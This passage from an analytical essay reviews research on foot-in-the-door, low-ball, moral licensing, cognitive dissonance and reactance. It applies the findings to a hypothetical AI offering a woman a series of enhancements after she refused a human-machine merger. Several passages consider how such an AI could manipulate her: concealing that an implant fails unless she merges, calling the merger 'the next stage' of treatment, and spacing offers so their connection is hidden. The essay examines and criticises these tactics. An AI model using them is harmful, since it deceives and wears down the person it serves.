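Dolinski's main objection concerns the time between the two requests, which averaged 4.4 days in the experiments covered by a 1983 review. During those days, other people also ask the participants for things. If each yes makes a person feel helpful and each no makes her feel unhelpful, the researcher's small request is only one of many that affect how she sees herself. Psychologists who ignore this treat their participants as though nothing had happened to them between the two requests.

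Nobody seemed to know how many requests people get, so Dolinski asked students in Poland to keep count. In the first study, twelve women kept a diary for four days. They averaged 9.3 requests a day and agreed to 76% of them. In the second, six women and six men sent a text message each time somebody asked them for something. Over three days, they averaged 11.8 requests a day and agreed to 62%. The requests ranged from telling someone the time to filling in a long questionnaire. Refusals came at no particular point in the sequence of requests.

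At those rates, people in both the experimental and control groups would hear about 40 to 50 other requests in 4.4 days and agree to about 30 of them. The groups would differ by a single yes, roughly 32 against 31, and it is hard to see why one more yes should change anybody's idea of who they are. In the lawn-sign experiment, with its two-week interval, people would have heard about 130 to 165 other requests.

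Dolinski's diary study of two dozen students can't establish how many favours a Californian housewife did in 1966, but his argument doesn't depend on the exact number. A better objection is that people learn little about themselves from most everyday requests. Bem's theory predicts that people infer nothing about themselves from telling someone the time, because ordinary politeness obviously explains it. Signing a petition for a cause may be rare enough to stand out. Dolinski answers that many experiments use a questionnaire as the first request, and nine of the twelve women in his study had been asked at least once during its four days to fill in a questionnaire or survey.

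Another possible reply is that people draw the inference only when the second request reminds them of the first. That would fit Tybout, Sternthal and Calder's idea that the outcome depends on what comes easily to mind. It would also explain why the small road-safety sign worked best before the large one. But it wouldn't easily explain why the petition about California's beauty worked too, if that result is reliable.

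Dolinski also points out that researchers have found the change in self-image only immediately after the first request, and never when they measured it later, such as the next day. The altruism questionnaire used to measure the change may itself cause it, because it makes people think about what they are like just after they have done something kind. People don't normally fill out such a questionnaire after agreeing to a request. Self-perception might therefore work better when the second request quickly follows the first, or when the requester keeps reminding people of what they agreed to, than over the long intervals it was supposed to explain.

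### When a token act lowers effort

Doing a small good deed can also make people less willing to do more good, or more willing to do something bad, an effect called moral licensing. A related worry is "slacktivism", in which people like a post or wear a badge instead of giving money or time. In 2013 UNICEF ran an advertisement with the slogan "Likes don't save lives", explaining that liking its page would vaccinate zero children against polio.

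Self-perception and licensing both start with a person thinking well of herself for having helped, but they can have opposite effects on how she answers the next request. A woman who signs a petition may decide that she is the sort of person who helps, and so help again (self-perception), or she may decide that she has done her bit and feel free to refuse (licensing).

The evidence for licensing is weaker than its fame suggests. Two earlier meta-analyses put the average effect at just over 0.3 standard deviations. But Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, note that both included only studies in which researchers predicted licensing, which left out most experiments likely to show the opposite. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, corrected for publication bias and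 got 0.18 with one method and slightly below zero with the other. In a preregistered experiment with 1,765 people, reported in *No Evidence of Within-Domain Moral Licensing in the Environmental Domain*, recalling past green behaviour did not reduce support for a green energy policy.

Ferguson and colleagues combined both kinds of experiment, with 217 results from more than 31,000 people. After a good deed, people became reliably more consistent only in foot-in-the-door studies that asked for help with good causes, with an effect of 0.44 standard deviations. Licensing appeared reliably only in studies that measured bad behaviour, such as cheating, with an effect of 0.25. So a small favour seems more likely to lead to another favour than to replace it, but it may also make people a little more relaxed about misbehaving. Ferguson and colleagues conclude that no current theory, including self-perception,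 readily explains this pattern.

An audience seems to matter too. In *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) analysed 115 experiments and found a small licensing effect overall, but the evidence for it was strong only when somebody was watching. They conclude that licensing is mainly about reputation. A person who has shown others that she is good has less need to show them again, whatever she thinks of herself.

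Motive may also matter. Moussaoui, Blondé and colleagues (2022), in *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?*, predicted that token support would increase later help from people who wanted to do good and reduce it from people who wanted to look good. They ran three experiments on blood donation and used short stories to prompt one motive or the other.

In the first experiment, students who read about helping an old person were more likely to volunteer for a donation campaign if they had accepted a badge, though most of those who accepted the badge never wore it. The badge made no difference to students who had read about impressing a job interviewer. The second experiment, in which people wrote slogans online, found no effect in either group. In the third, the researchers approached students two weeks before a real blood drive. Among those who had read the interview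 story, writing a slogan lowered the odds of giving blood to about a tenth of what they were without it, but the estimate is so imprecise that the true reduction could be tiny. Together, the three experiments confirm neither prediction.

The stories may not have changed people's motives much anyway. In the second experiment, people who had read about the job interview reported slightly less desire to impress than the others, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

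Donnelly (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, lists several other factors that might determine which effect occurs. In this account, licensing is more likely when the good act was recent, concrete or required no sacrifice, or when people see it as progress towards a goal. Consistency is more likely when the act was long ago or required sacrifice, when people think about their traits rather than what they did, or when they see the act as a commitment. But the distinction between recent and distant acts comes from a 2012 study by Conway and Peetz, and when researchers later tried to replicate part of it, people who recalled a recent good deed gave more. Sacrifice can't fully explain the difference either, because most first requests in foot-in-the-door experiments require almost none and still raise compliance.

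The factors with the strongest evidence so far are the kind of behaviour that comes second and the presence of an audience. In a series of requests, the total effect may matter more than the effect of any single step. FernUni's *Net effects of moral licensing*, a summary of laboratory experiments, reports that repeated chances to do good can increase the total good that people do, even when one good act makes the next less likely.

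### What a small yes is worth as evidence

If self-perception works as Bem described, it gives a person a new reason to agree. She helps with the food drive partly because she believes she cares about homelessness, and she believes this partly because she signed a petition. How good that reason is depends on how much her signature reveals about her.

Suppose that half the people in a town care about homelessness. A polite student with a petition gets signatures from 98% of those who care and 94% of those who don't. Someone who signs should raise her estimate of the chance that she cares from 50% to about 51%. If the student instead asks for a Saturday, and 40% of those who care agree but only 10% of the others do, someone who says yes should raise her estimate to 80%.

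A requester using the foot-in-the-door tactic starts with a request that almost everybody grants. In the badge experiment, only one student refused. When nearly everyone says yes, a person learns almost nothing about herself by agreeing. If she concludes that she is especially devoted to the cause, she is probably wrong, because the requester chose an act that would mislead her. He hasn't lied to her, as he would have by calling her exceptionally caring without believing it.

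She may also be right about herself. Many people never volunteer because nobody asks them, and a small favour can show someone that she enjoys helping or cares more than she realised. The belief can also become true over time if thinking of herself as helpful leads her to help more often. The requester could make a mistake less likely by mentioning that almost everyone says yes, since Gorassini and Olson found that this kind of information lowered people's ratings of their own helpfulness. Whether leaving it out counts as manipulation depends on how manipulation is defined.

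The woman who refused the merger could make the same mistake. After accepting help with her sleep, then memory support and an implant, she might conclude that she is someone who wants to be enhanced. Bem's theory gives some reason to doubt that she would, since she had a clear view of the merger and each treatment had an obvious benefit that explains her choice. But if she did, and accepted the merger for that reason, she would be relying on poor evidence, because many people who would never merge with a machine would like to sleep better. Her earlier refusal is much better evidence of what she wanted, because she was considering the merger itself.

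## Staying consistent and sticking to a decision

People can agree to a second request without seeing themselves any differently. A woman who has signed a petition may feel that it would look odd to refuse to help with the food drive. Psychologists call this the consistency motive, the wish to act, and be seen to act, in line with one's past behavior. Or she may have promised to help on Saturday and not want to back out, even after learning that the work starts at dawn. This reluctance to abandon a decision already made is called commitment. Isenberg and Brauer (2022), in *Commitment consistency*, quote a 1966 definition of commitment as the "pledging or binding of the individual to behavioral acts".

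Commitment and the consistency motive often go together, but commitment influences fewer decisions. If a man has decided to cycle to work on Monday, commitment may get him onto his bicycle in the rain, but it gives him no reason to join a campaign for cycle lanes. The consistency motive might give him one, if he thinks that refusing would make him look like a hypocrite.

### Telling the explanations apart

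The self-perception, consistency and commitment explanations share many predictions. All three imply that people who do a small favour will be more likely to agree to a later request if they chose freely to do the favour, and that pressure will weaken the effect. Many experiments that seem to support one explanation therefore support the others too.

Dolinski describes a 1987 experiment in which Nancy Eisenberg and colleagues gave children coupons for toys and asked them to give one up for poor children. A day or two later, the children could either play or do the dull job of sorting coloured paper for children in hospital. The earlier request made no difference to 5- and 6-year-olds, but it clearly raised helping among 10- and 11-year-olds. The researchers reasoned that young children can't yet draw conclusions about themselves from what they have done. But a child who can't do that also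 has little reason to worry about being consistent, so a desire for consistency could also explain the result.

The explanations do differ on some points:

| What the researcher changes | Self-perception | Consistency motive | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person agrees to the first request but can't carry it out | Weaker effect, because she has done less | Little change, because she still said yes | Same or stronger effect, because her promise is still open |
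| The second request is for something different | Works if both requests fit the same idea of herself | Works if refusing would seem inconsistent | Little or no effect |
| The person cares little about consistency | Little change | Little or no effect | No clear prediction |

### People who care about consistency

Cialdini, Trost and Newsom (1995) tested the consistency motive with a questionnaire that measures how much people prefer to be consistent. They later telephoned some of the people who had filled it in and asked them three short questions about television programmes. Then they asked them to complete a 50-item questionnaire. The control group got only the request for the long questionnaire. Dolinski reports these results:

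| Preference for consistency | Agreed after the three questions | Agreed in the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 68% (45 of 66) | 71% (49 of 69) |
| High | 66% (33 of 50) | 50% (27 of 54) |
| Everyone | 67.2% (78 of 116) | 61.8% (76 of 123) |

The gap is 16 points among people with a high preference for consistency and zero among the rest, so it averages only about 5 points overall. If other experiments also mixed these two groups, that would help explain why the average effect of foot-in-the-door is small.

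The numbers are less conclusive than they look. In groups this small, chance alone would produce a 16-point gap about one time in ten, and a difference this large between the high and low scorers' gaps about one time in eight. The high scorers also agreed about as often as the low scorers after the first request, but they refused more often when they got the long questionnaire without it.

Later experiments give some support. *When Saying Yes Leads to Saying No* reports two studies with 280 students in all. Foot-in-the-door worked on people with a high preference for consistency when the researchers reminded them of their earlier help. The same reminder made people with a low preference less likely to agree than if they had never received the first request. But Comello, Myrick and Raphiou's study of a cancer-awareness appeal suggests the opposite. A related trait, such as self-concept clarity,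 may also be responsible.

The consistency motive has one clear advantage over self-perception, in that it avoids Dolinski's objection that people hear many other requests between the first and the second. A person only needs to remember, when the second request comes, that she agreed to something similar, whereas self-perception requires a changed self-image to last through all the requests in between.

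### Commitment and the freedom to refuse

In his 1971 theory of commitment, Kiesler proposed that people who freely choose a course of action feel obliged to continue it even if conditions change. The obligation can remain after their reasons for choosing it have disappeared.

The French psychologists Robert-Vincent Joule and Jean-Léon Beauvois developed this into an account of what they call freely consented submission, in which someone does what another person wanted her to do but feels that nobody made her do it. In their view, circumstances commit a person to an act when she can attribute it only to herself. According to *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024), Kiesler thought that attitudes change more as commitment increases, while Beauvois and Joule thought that commitment either changes them or doesn't.

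The theory implies a problem for anyone who wants to make offers fairly. Telling a person that she is free to refuse may well help her to refuse. But if she says yes anyway, the reminder removes an excuse for changing her mind, because she can no longer tell herself that somebody pushed her into it.

Joule and two colleagues showed in 1989 that people may even transfer a commitment to a substitute. They promised students 30 francs for taking part in an interesting experiment on emotions. When the students arrived, the researchers told them it was cancelled and offered them an unpaid memory experiment instead. Three times as many agreed as in a control group that had heard only about the memory experiment. But the students had already made the trip, so some may have stayed because they had nothing else to do with the hour.

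### The low-ball

In the low-ball tactic, a request becomes more burdensome after a person agrees to it. This is a better test of commitment than foot-in-the-door, because the requested action stays the same and only the burden changes.

Robert Cialdini and three colleagues ran the first experiments on the low-ball tactic in 1978, after noticing that car dealers used it. They invited students to take part in a study that began at 7 a.m. They told the control group about the early start immediately, but told the low-ball group only after those students had agreed to come. In the low-ball group, 56% finally agreed and 53% turned up, compared with 31% and 24% of the control group. All but one of the 19 low-ball students who agreed turned up, so the tactic increased attendance as well as agreement.

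In another of the experiments, students could choose between two studies. Most (81%) chose the duller one because it earned two hours of course credit instead of one. The researchers then announced that this was a mistake and that both earned one hour. 61% still stayed with the duller study, while only 31% of a control group chose it. Among students the researchers had pushed hard to choose the duller study, only 41% stayed with it. Kiesler's theory predicts this, since a choice made under pressure should create less commitment.

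### Loyalty to the action or to the person

Students who stick to a decision may feel committed to the action, or they may not want to let down the person they promised. Jerry Burger and Richard Petty tried to distinguish these explanations in 1981. They offered students course credit for taking part in an experiment, then withdrew the credit and asked again.

| Who made the second request | Agreed at first | Agreed without the credit |
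|---|---|---|
| The same person | 13 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| A different person | 14 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Control group (asked once, without credit) | | 4 of 20 |

The effect disappeared when a different person made the second request. If commitment to the action had caused the effect, it should have persisted no matter who asked, because the action was the same in every group.

In another experiment, Burger and Petty sent a man round a student dormitory to ask people to display a charity poster. He gave some of them a poster and told others that he had just run out. Later, either he or someone else asked them to volunteer that evening. The students who had not received a poster were more likely to volunteer, but only if the same man asked. Self-perception predicts the opposite, since the students who got a poster had done more for the charity. It seems that the students without a poster still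 owed the man a favor, which the others had already done.

Politeness also affects whether people stick to a decision. In 2002, Konrad Maj tested this with a bookseller who offered students study materials for $15, then told them the price was really $20. When the seller apologised sincerely, 62.5% still bought the materials, compared with 34% of a control group that heard the higher price from the start. When he didn't apologise, slightly under 25% bought them. Dolinski concludes that people find it hard to break off an exchange with somebody who is treating them well. But a seller who raises his price without apologising may also look like a cheat, which could cancel out any commitment the students felt.

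People may also agree to the higher price because they don't want to look cheap or insincere. In two experiments from 2003, requesters interrupted some people before they could say yes to the first price. These people agreed to the higher price less often than people who had said yes aloud. But Burger and Caputo (2015), in *The low-ball compliance procedure*, point out that a spoken promise should also strengthen commitment to the action or to the requester, so the result doesn't show which process is responsible. They think all three probably contribute. Preference for consistency also seems to play a part. Maksim and Śpiewak (2023), in *Preference for consistency as a moderator of the low-ball technique*, found the strongest low-ball effect among people who scored high on it.

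### How well the low-ball works

Burger and Caputo combined 19 published comparisons. In the low-ball groups, 53.7% of people agreed, compared with 32.6% of the controls, which gives an r of .21 and an odds ratio of 2.41. In Burger's 1999 review, the gap for foot-in-the-door was 13 percentage points.

Burger and Caputo added up the raw counts, as Burger had in 1999, but here this barely affects the result. Averaging the gaps from each experiment gives about 22 points, and leaving out three experiments by Guéguen makes almost no difference. The figures for the separate experiments add up to 20 more people in each group than Burger and Caputo's totals, but correcting this leaves the gap at about 21 points. The main reason to expect a smaller true effect is that they included only published studies, most with fewer than 60 people in a group.

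The price can't rise by much. In a 1989 experiment, researchers got some people to agree to give less than $2 to the American Cancer Society, then asked everyone for $2.

| First amount | Gave the full $2 |
|---|---|
| $1.50 | 40.5% |
| $1.00 | 18.9% |
| $0.50 | 10.8% |
| None (control group) | 26.3% |

Across the five comparisons in which the cost rose by at least half, 27.6% of the low-ball groups agreed and 35.5% of the controls did. This difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign of the usual benefit. Burger and Caputo suggest that a big increase may provoke reactance, where people refuse in order to reassert a freedom that feels threatened. People may also compare the new cost with the old one and find it unreasonable.

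### A hidden cost and a hidden plan

The low-ball depends on hiding something about what the person agrees to. The researchers in 1978 knew that their study began at 7 a.m. but did not mention this before the students agreed to come.

A foot-in-the-door series can work without hiding what any request involves. The women in Palo Alto agreed to answer some questions about soap, and the survey involved exactly what the caller had led them to expect. He didn't tell them that he would ask for something larger three days later. They might have wanted to know that, but it didn't make the survey any more demanding, and they could refuse the household search without losing anything.

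The same distinction applies to the woman who refused the merger. The AI told her the truth about her memory implant, including that surgeons could remove it at any time. Suppose instead that the implant would stop working after two years unless she merged, and the AI knew this but didn't tell her. She would then have accepted the implant on false terms, and the series would contain a low-ball. The offer would be dishonest even if every statement the AI made were true.

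### More of the same task

In some foot-in-the-door experiments, the requester asks a few questions and then immediately asks the person to answer more. Burger's 1999 review calls this the continued-questions procedure. It nearly doubled compliance compared with the control groups (r = .25), an effect well above the average for foot-in-the-door. Burger's explanation is that the second request feels like more of the same task. The person has already begun a survey, so she is deciding whether to stop in the middle of a favour rather than whether to do one.

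This may be closer to commitment than to self-perception, because she can keep answering without concluding anything about herself. The television experiment by Cialdini, Trost and Newsom had much the same form but worked less well, with an overall gap of only 5 points.

A series of enhancements could have a similar effect if each one felt like a further stage of treatment. A woman who has had three successful procedures from the same provider might accept the fourth routinely. Calling the merger "the next stage of your memory support" would encourage this, even if it were technically accurate. Describing it as the merger she turned down would make clear that she faces a separate decision.

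### What she has already spent

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that a person has spent and can't get back. Many people see it as a reason to continue, since stopping would seem to waste it. Economists usually consider this a mistake, because the cost is the same whatever the person does next.

Sunk costs are different from commitment. The students who agreed to the 7 a.m. study had done nothing but say yes before they learned the time, so the low-ball can work without any sunk cost. In a series of operations, sunk costs and commitment could both influence the same decision.

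Earlier steps can also give a person a good reason to continue. Suppose that recovering from the merger takes two months for someone without an implant, but two weeks for someone who has one. The woman who already has an implant would now recover faster than she would have when she first refused, and she can reasonably take that into account. The weeks she spent recovering from the implant surgery are not a reason to merge. Merging won't bring them back, and refusing won't waste them, because she keeps her better memory either way. If every step is worth having for its own sake, she can stop at any point without losing what she has gained.

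### Cognitive dissonance and the 2024 replication

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with one another or with what they do. Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that people try to relieve it, often by changing a belief to fit their behaviour. On this theory, someone who has granted a small request might agree to a larger one to avoid the discomfort of acting inconsistently.

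Researchers usually test dissonance theory with induced-compliance experiments, in which people write arguments for something they oppose. They remind some participants that they are free to refuse and simply tell others to begin. People who feel free have no outside excuse for what they wrote, so they should feel more dissonance and change their attitudes more. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, based their test on a 1983 experiment that found a very large effect with only ten people in each group.

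Thirty-nine laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 students. In nearly all the laboratories, the students who argued against their own views wrote in favour of higher tuition fees at their own university. A third group could also refuse, but wrote about other policies the university might consider. After exclusions, the main analysis covered 3,822 students, who answered on scales from 1 to 9.

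| Group | How free they felt to decline | Support for the policy afterwards | Average change in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for the policy, free to refuse | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Argued for the policy, told to begin | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Wrote about other policies, free to refuse | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 |

(The changes come from the smaller number of students who had also given their opinion at least a week earlier.)

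The reminder made students feel freer, but it didn't change their attitudes. The difference between the two groups that argued for the policy was −0.03 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04), while earlier meta-analyses had estimated the effect at 0.5 to 0.8. Writing the arguments had a small effect on attitudes compared with writing about other policies (0.26 standard deviations), whether or not the students felt free.

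Dissonance could explain that small effect, since students who argued against their own views reported feeling more conflicted. But those who felt most conflicted ended up supporting the policy less, and Vaidis and colleagues found no evidence that discomfort caused the change. The students may instead have persuaded themselves by thinking of good arguments.

Critics replied that the students who were told to begin still felt moderately free, so both groups may have experienced dissonance. Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, reanalysed the data and found that, among students who argued for the policy, those who felt freer changed their attitudes more. Sleegers and colleagues answer that this is only a correlation, since students with strong opinions might both feel less free and be less likely to change their attitudes. They also found nine earlier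 studies that reported support for the theory although their low-choice groups had felt even freer than the students told to begin.

The older evidence is weak in any case. Sleegers and colleagues examined about a hundred earlier induced-compliance studies, which averaged 17 people per group. Detecting an effect of typical size for social psychology takes about 86 per group, and none of the studies had that many. In another popular test, people rate several items, choose between two they rated similarly, and then rate the items again. Izuma and Murayama (2013) warn of a serious flaw in this test in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*. Ratings are imprecise, so a person's choice may reveal which item she already preferred, and her second ratings of the two can differ more than her first even if choosing didn't change her preferences. This is much like the screening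 problem in foot-in-the-door experiments.

For foot-in-the-door, the replication mainly weakens the idea that free choice makes people adjust their attitudes to fit a small favour. Dissonance was never a natural explanation for that, since few people have to act against their beliefs to answer questions about soap. The replication didn't test whether people agree to a second request to avoid feeling inconsistent, or whether they stick more firmly to a decision they made freely. The best evidence for the latter is still the 1978 experiment on course credit, which had only 48 students in each main group.

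The small effect of writing arguments could matter in a series of offers. If an AI asked a woman to list the benefits of merging before it made the offer, she might come to like the idea more, even if the AI also reminded her she could refuse. The shift would probably be small, since the students who wrote in favour of higher fees still rated their support at only about 2.6 out of 9 afterwards.

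## Who asks, how soon, and when the tactic backfires

Self-perception, the consistency motive and commitment all make a second yes more likely. But a first request can also make people refuse something they would have accepted if asked directly. The risk seems greatest when the same person asks for something bigger straight away. Psychologists usually explain this by reactance or the norm of reciprocity.

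### Reactance

The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in his 1966 theory of reactance that when something threatens a freedom people believe they have, they want to restore it. An attempt to persuade someone can be a threat, just as a ban can. Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues (2026) report in *Don't Tread on Me* that people tend to resist more when they see a strong intention to persuade them. They may become hostile to the persuader or do the opposite of what the persuader wants.

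A small request rarely looks like a threat to anyone's freedom, but a second request can change how the first one looks. A woman who has answered questions about soap, and is then asked to let six men search her cupboards, may realise that the questions were meant to make her more likely to agree. She may also wonder what the caller will ask for next, and refusing puts a stop to the requests. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* lists concern about deception as a separate motive for resisting, and she might well feel that too.

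There is good evidence that pushy wording causes reactance. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), which combines 33 studies, found more reactance after messages that threatened people's freedom than after milder ones (r = .20). Angrier people were also less persuaded (r = −.23), though this is only a correlation. In *Words that trigger*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) pooled 35 sets of results on health messages, covering 10,658 people. The results broadly fit reactance theory but varied a lot between studies. Most of this research compares words such as "must" and "perhaps", so it provides little evidence about a series of polite requests.

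### The unreturned favour

The norm of reciprocity is the social rule that people should return favours and concessions. It may help the requester in door-in-the-face, because the other person feels she should match his concession.

In foot-in-the-door, the norm of reciprocity works against the requester. The person he asked has done him a favour and received nothing in return, so if anyone owes a favour, he does. When he immediately asks for a larger one, he seems to be taking advantage of her. Most people would feel the same about a neighbour who borrowed their ladder and immediately asked for their car too.

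Reactance and reciprocity both predict that the target will resist a second request less if it comes from a different person or after a delay. A new requester owes her nothing, and she has no reason to think that he planned the first request. After a delay, she is less likely to connect the requests or to feel that the first favour is still unpaid. Researchers therefore can't tell from compliance rates alone which process is at work. They could try to separate the two by having the original requester return the first favour before making the second request. That should settle the debt, but it wouldn't make his plan any less obvious.

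### Four ways of making the second request

Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999), in *When Manipulation Backfires*, varied the requester and the delay in one experiment. People who had agreed to a small request received a larger one from the same person or someone else, either immediately or two days later. A control group received only the larger request, and 27.0% agreed.

| Who made the second request | Agreed when asked at once | Agreed when asked two days later |
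|---|---|---|
| The same person | 7.0% | 62.5% |
| A different person | 51.4% | 50.0% |

Three of the four versions raised compliance by 23 points or more. The fourth, in which the same person made both requests without a delay, cut it by 20 points, to 7.0%. When the same person waited two days before the second request, 62.5% agreed. The delay made no difference when a different person made the second request.

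The percentages imply groups of about 40 people. With groups that small, chance would produce a 20-point drop only two or three times in a hundred, so the backfire is probably real, though its size is uncertain. The differences among the three successful versions could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that the same person does better than a stranger after a delay.

Only people who had agreed to the first request heard the second, and this screening may have inflated the three successes. It can't explain the backfire, though, because if the people in that group were already more obliging than the controls, the true drop was larger than 20 points.

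Other experiments with a different second requester and little or no delay are consistent with these results. Dolinski describes one in which a man asked passers-by in a Polish city for directions to a street that didn't exist. About 100 metres further on, a woman asked them to watch her heavy bag while she visited a friend on the fifth floor. 58% agreed, compared with 34% of people the man hadn't asked for directions. In a 1975 experiment by Seymour Uranowitz, a man asked women in supermarkets to guard his shopping while he looked for a lost dollar. Soon after he left, 80% of them told another shopper that she had dropped a parcel, compared with 35% of women he hadn't asked. The tactic worked within minutes in both experiments, so it doesn't need a delay if a new person makes the second request.

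### How often it backfires

Burger's 1999 review sorts earlier experiments into the same four combinations. In 12 of the 24 comparisons where the same person made the second request without a delay, people agreed less often after a first request than in the control group. If the tactic had its average effect of 13 points in every comparison, and each group had 40 people, chance would produce only two or three such reversals. So in this combination the tactic either does nothing on average or raises agreement in some experiments and lowers it in others.

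Burger's figures for different requesters mistakenly include the soap survey. Freedman and Fraser report that the same person made both requests in that experiment, so it belongs with the experiments in which the same person asked again after a delay. Removing it barely changes the totals.

The tactic backfired in two experiments from the 1980s on ordinary appeals for help. In 1980, Harari and two colleagues had students ask professors for help, and a small first request made the professors less willing to grant a larger one. In the 1989 experiment on gifts to the American Cancer Society, which also tested the low-ball, only 2.7% of the foot-in-the-door group donated, compared with 26.3% of the controls. Those percentages fit 1 person out of 37 and 10 out of 38. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred.

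Yet some requesters do well by asking again at once, as in the continued-questions procedure. Dolinski also cites a 1978 study in which Peter Reingen asked students for money to fight heart disease. He raised far more when he first asked them a few questions about the charity in the same conversation. It may matter whether the second request seems to follow naturally from the first or looks like the real purpose behind it.

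A website may also provoke less resistance than a person. In Guéguen and Jacob's online study, the petition raised compliance even though the same organisation made both requests with no delay between them. Visitors may not feel that a web page is exploiting them. The evidence is weak, given the doubts about Guéguen's other work, but the question matters because a series of enhancements might also be offered on a screen.

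### Why waiting helps

Tybout and colleagues explained the effect of delay by what a person has in mind when she hears the second request. Remembering her own behaviour ("I agreed last time") makes her more likely to agree again, while noticing the requester's behaviour ("he's asking for more") makes her more likely to refuse. According to Dolinski, the theory holds that a delay makes the escalation less noticeable. In door-in-the-face, by contrast, the requester wants her to notice that he has lowered his demands, so he should ask again immediately.

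The theory doesn't explain why, after a few days, she would forget his growing demands but not that she agreed. Perhaps people remember what they did for longer than they remember exactly how somebody asked.

Dolinski tested these timing predictions in student dormitories. A researcher asked students to help a blind student by either completing a survey that took about half an hour or recording five pages of a psychology textbook. About half agreed to the first request, whichever it was. The researcher then made the other request, both to those who had agreed and to those who had refused, either immediately or two or three days later.

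| Answer to the first request | Agreed to the second without delay | Agreed to the second after two or three days |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60% (59 of 98) | 76% (74 of 97) |
| No | 58% (59 of 102) | 39% (40 of 103) |

After a delay, students who had agreed to the first request were more likely to agree to the second, while those who had refused the first were less likely to. The two effects nearly cancel out, so 59% of all the students agreed without a delay and 57% agreed after one. Dolinski notes that earlier meta-analyses also found little effect of delay in foot-in-the-door experiments. Refusals probably don't explain that finding, because those experiments depend mostly on people who said yes. A more likely reason is that the meta-analyses combined experiments in which the same person made both requests with experiments in which different people did, which would weaken any effect that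 occurs only when the same person asks.

A requester can use these results by choosing when to ask again based on the first answer. If he waits after a yes and asks again at once after a no, 66.8% agree to the second request. If he makes the same requests with the opposite timing, 49.3% agree to the second, almost no gain over the 48.8% of students who agreed when they heard that request first.

The experiment doesn't prove that students resented the escalation, since the researchers chose two requests of about equal difficulty. Someone who has just spent half an hour on a survey may be tired or have other things to do. Tiredness can't explain why people who had refused the first request became less helpful after a delay. That could be because their sense that the researcher had made a concession faded.

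A short delay between requests causes resistance, but in *When Saying Yes Leads to Saying No*, reminding people of their earlier help was enough to overcome it if they had a strong preference for consistency. A requester who opens with "You were so kind to answer my questions" may therefore get a second yes at once from these people, but may put off those who care little about consistency.

### What other people did

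A requester may also mention that most other people have agreed, which can have two opposite effects. It encourages people to conform by making agreement seem normal. But it also gives them an outside explanation for their first yes, so they learn less about themselves from it. If a woman hears that nearly everyone on her street signed the petition, she has little reason to think she is unusually public-spirited, but she may feel more pressure to go along with whatever her neighbors do next.

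News that most people refuse reverses both effects, so her signature seems to reveal more about her, but helping seems less expected. Results from a 1981 experiment by William DeJong suggest that this kind of information can either cancel or strengthen the foot-in-the-door effect. The outcome presumably depends on whether people use the news to judge themselves or to decide what is normal.

This complicates the idea that a requester can make his first request fairer by mentioning that almost everyone agrees to it, since the same information may make people more likely to agree to the next request. If a doctor tells a patient that most people with her implant later chose the merger, that is useful to know, particularly if they were glad they did, but it may persuade her mainly because she doesn't want to be the odd one out. She would need to know how many of them had once refused, as she did.

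### What patience removes

The annoyance people feel at a second request is useful because it helps them notice that the requests are connected and that somebody wants something from them. A requester who waits a few days, or sends a colleague, avoids much of that annoyance without changing what he asks for. In the Chartrand experiment, far more people accepted the larger request when it came two days later, though it was no more attractive.

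The warning isn't very accurate. It can make someone refuse a good offer because it came at the wrong moment. It can also carry over from the person who prompted it to someone else. Dolinski recalls buying an overpriced air freshener from a man who had helped him park, then turning down a boy who offered to wash his car, partly because he felt "had" by the first seller, though the boy's water was also filthy. *The reactive spiral* (2024) gives preliminary evidence that reactance from one threat can carry over to an unrelated one. A writing task that induced reactance didn't significantly change people's intentions after they read a restrictive message, but it did have an indirect effect through greater anger, a stronger sense of threat and more negative attitudes.

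The woman who refused the merger would probably notice if the AI fixed her sleep on Monday and proposed the merger on Tuesday. She knows she can refuse, because she already has, and raising it again so soon would look like an attempt to wear her down. An AI can easily wait a year between offers, and each one would then be more likely to seem like a separate conversation.

A long gap between operations is not in itself a sign of bad faith, because it gives her more time to recover, see whether each treatment works, talk to other people and consider each offer. But it also makes the connection between the offers harder to see, and if she doesn't know that they lead to the merger, she can't use the extra time to think about that.

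## Long series of steps, and offers that benefit the person asked

Most foot-in-the-door experiments ask for a small favour and then a larger one. By contrast, a person could receive dozens of enhancement offers, and these benefit the person who accepts them. A few experiments have used more than two requests or asked people to do something for their own good, but there is much less evidence on these cases than on favours.

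### Two small requests before the large one

In 1981, Goldman, Creason and McCall tested a "two-feet-in-the-door" procedure and found that making two initial requests before the target request worked better than making one. They explained this by self-perception, which a second small favour should strengthen. *Disrupt Pique Technique* (Jacob, Guéguen and colleagues, 2024) cites their result and a similar one that Dolinski published in 2000.

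Jacob and colleagues also cite a 2016 experiment, co-authored by Guéguen, in which researchers asked students to stop smoking for 24 hours. Making either one or two small requests beforehand made students more likely to say they would stop. But only the students who had received two small requests were significantly more likely than the control group to go without cigarettes. As with the Polish and Ukrainian replications, that difference in significance doesn't prove that two requests worked better than one.

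As reported, this experiment is the most relevant to a series of enhancements. It had three requests, the students stood to benefit, and the researchers recorded what they did as well as what they said. It needs an independent replication because of the doubts about Guéguen's other work, although it isn't one of the five Guéguen papers whose retraction Retraction Watch reported in 2025.

The same goes for a study of the "four walls" technique, in which a salesman, before making his pitch, asks several questions that almost everyone will answer with a yes. Guéguen (2013) reported that people who had said yes several times were more likely to agree to a further request than people who had said no or had heard no earlier request. He also wrote that 43% of the women in Freedman and Fraser's experiment agreed to the household search, but the correct figure was 52.8%.

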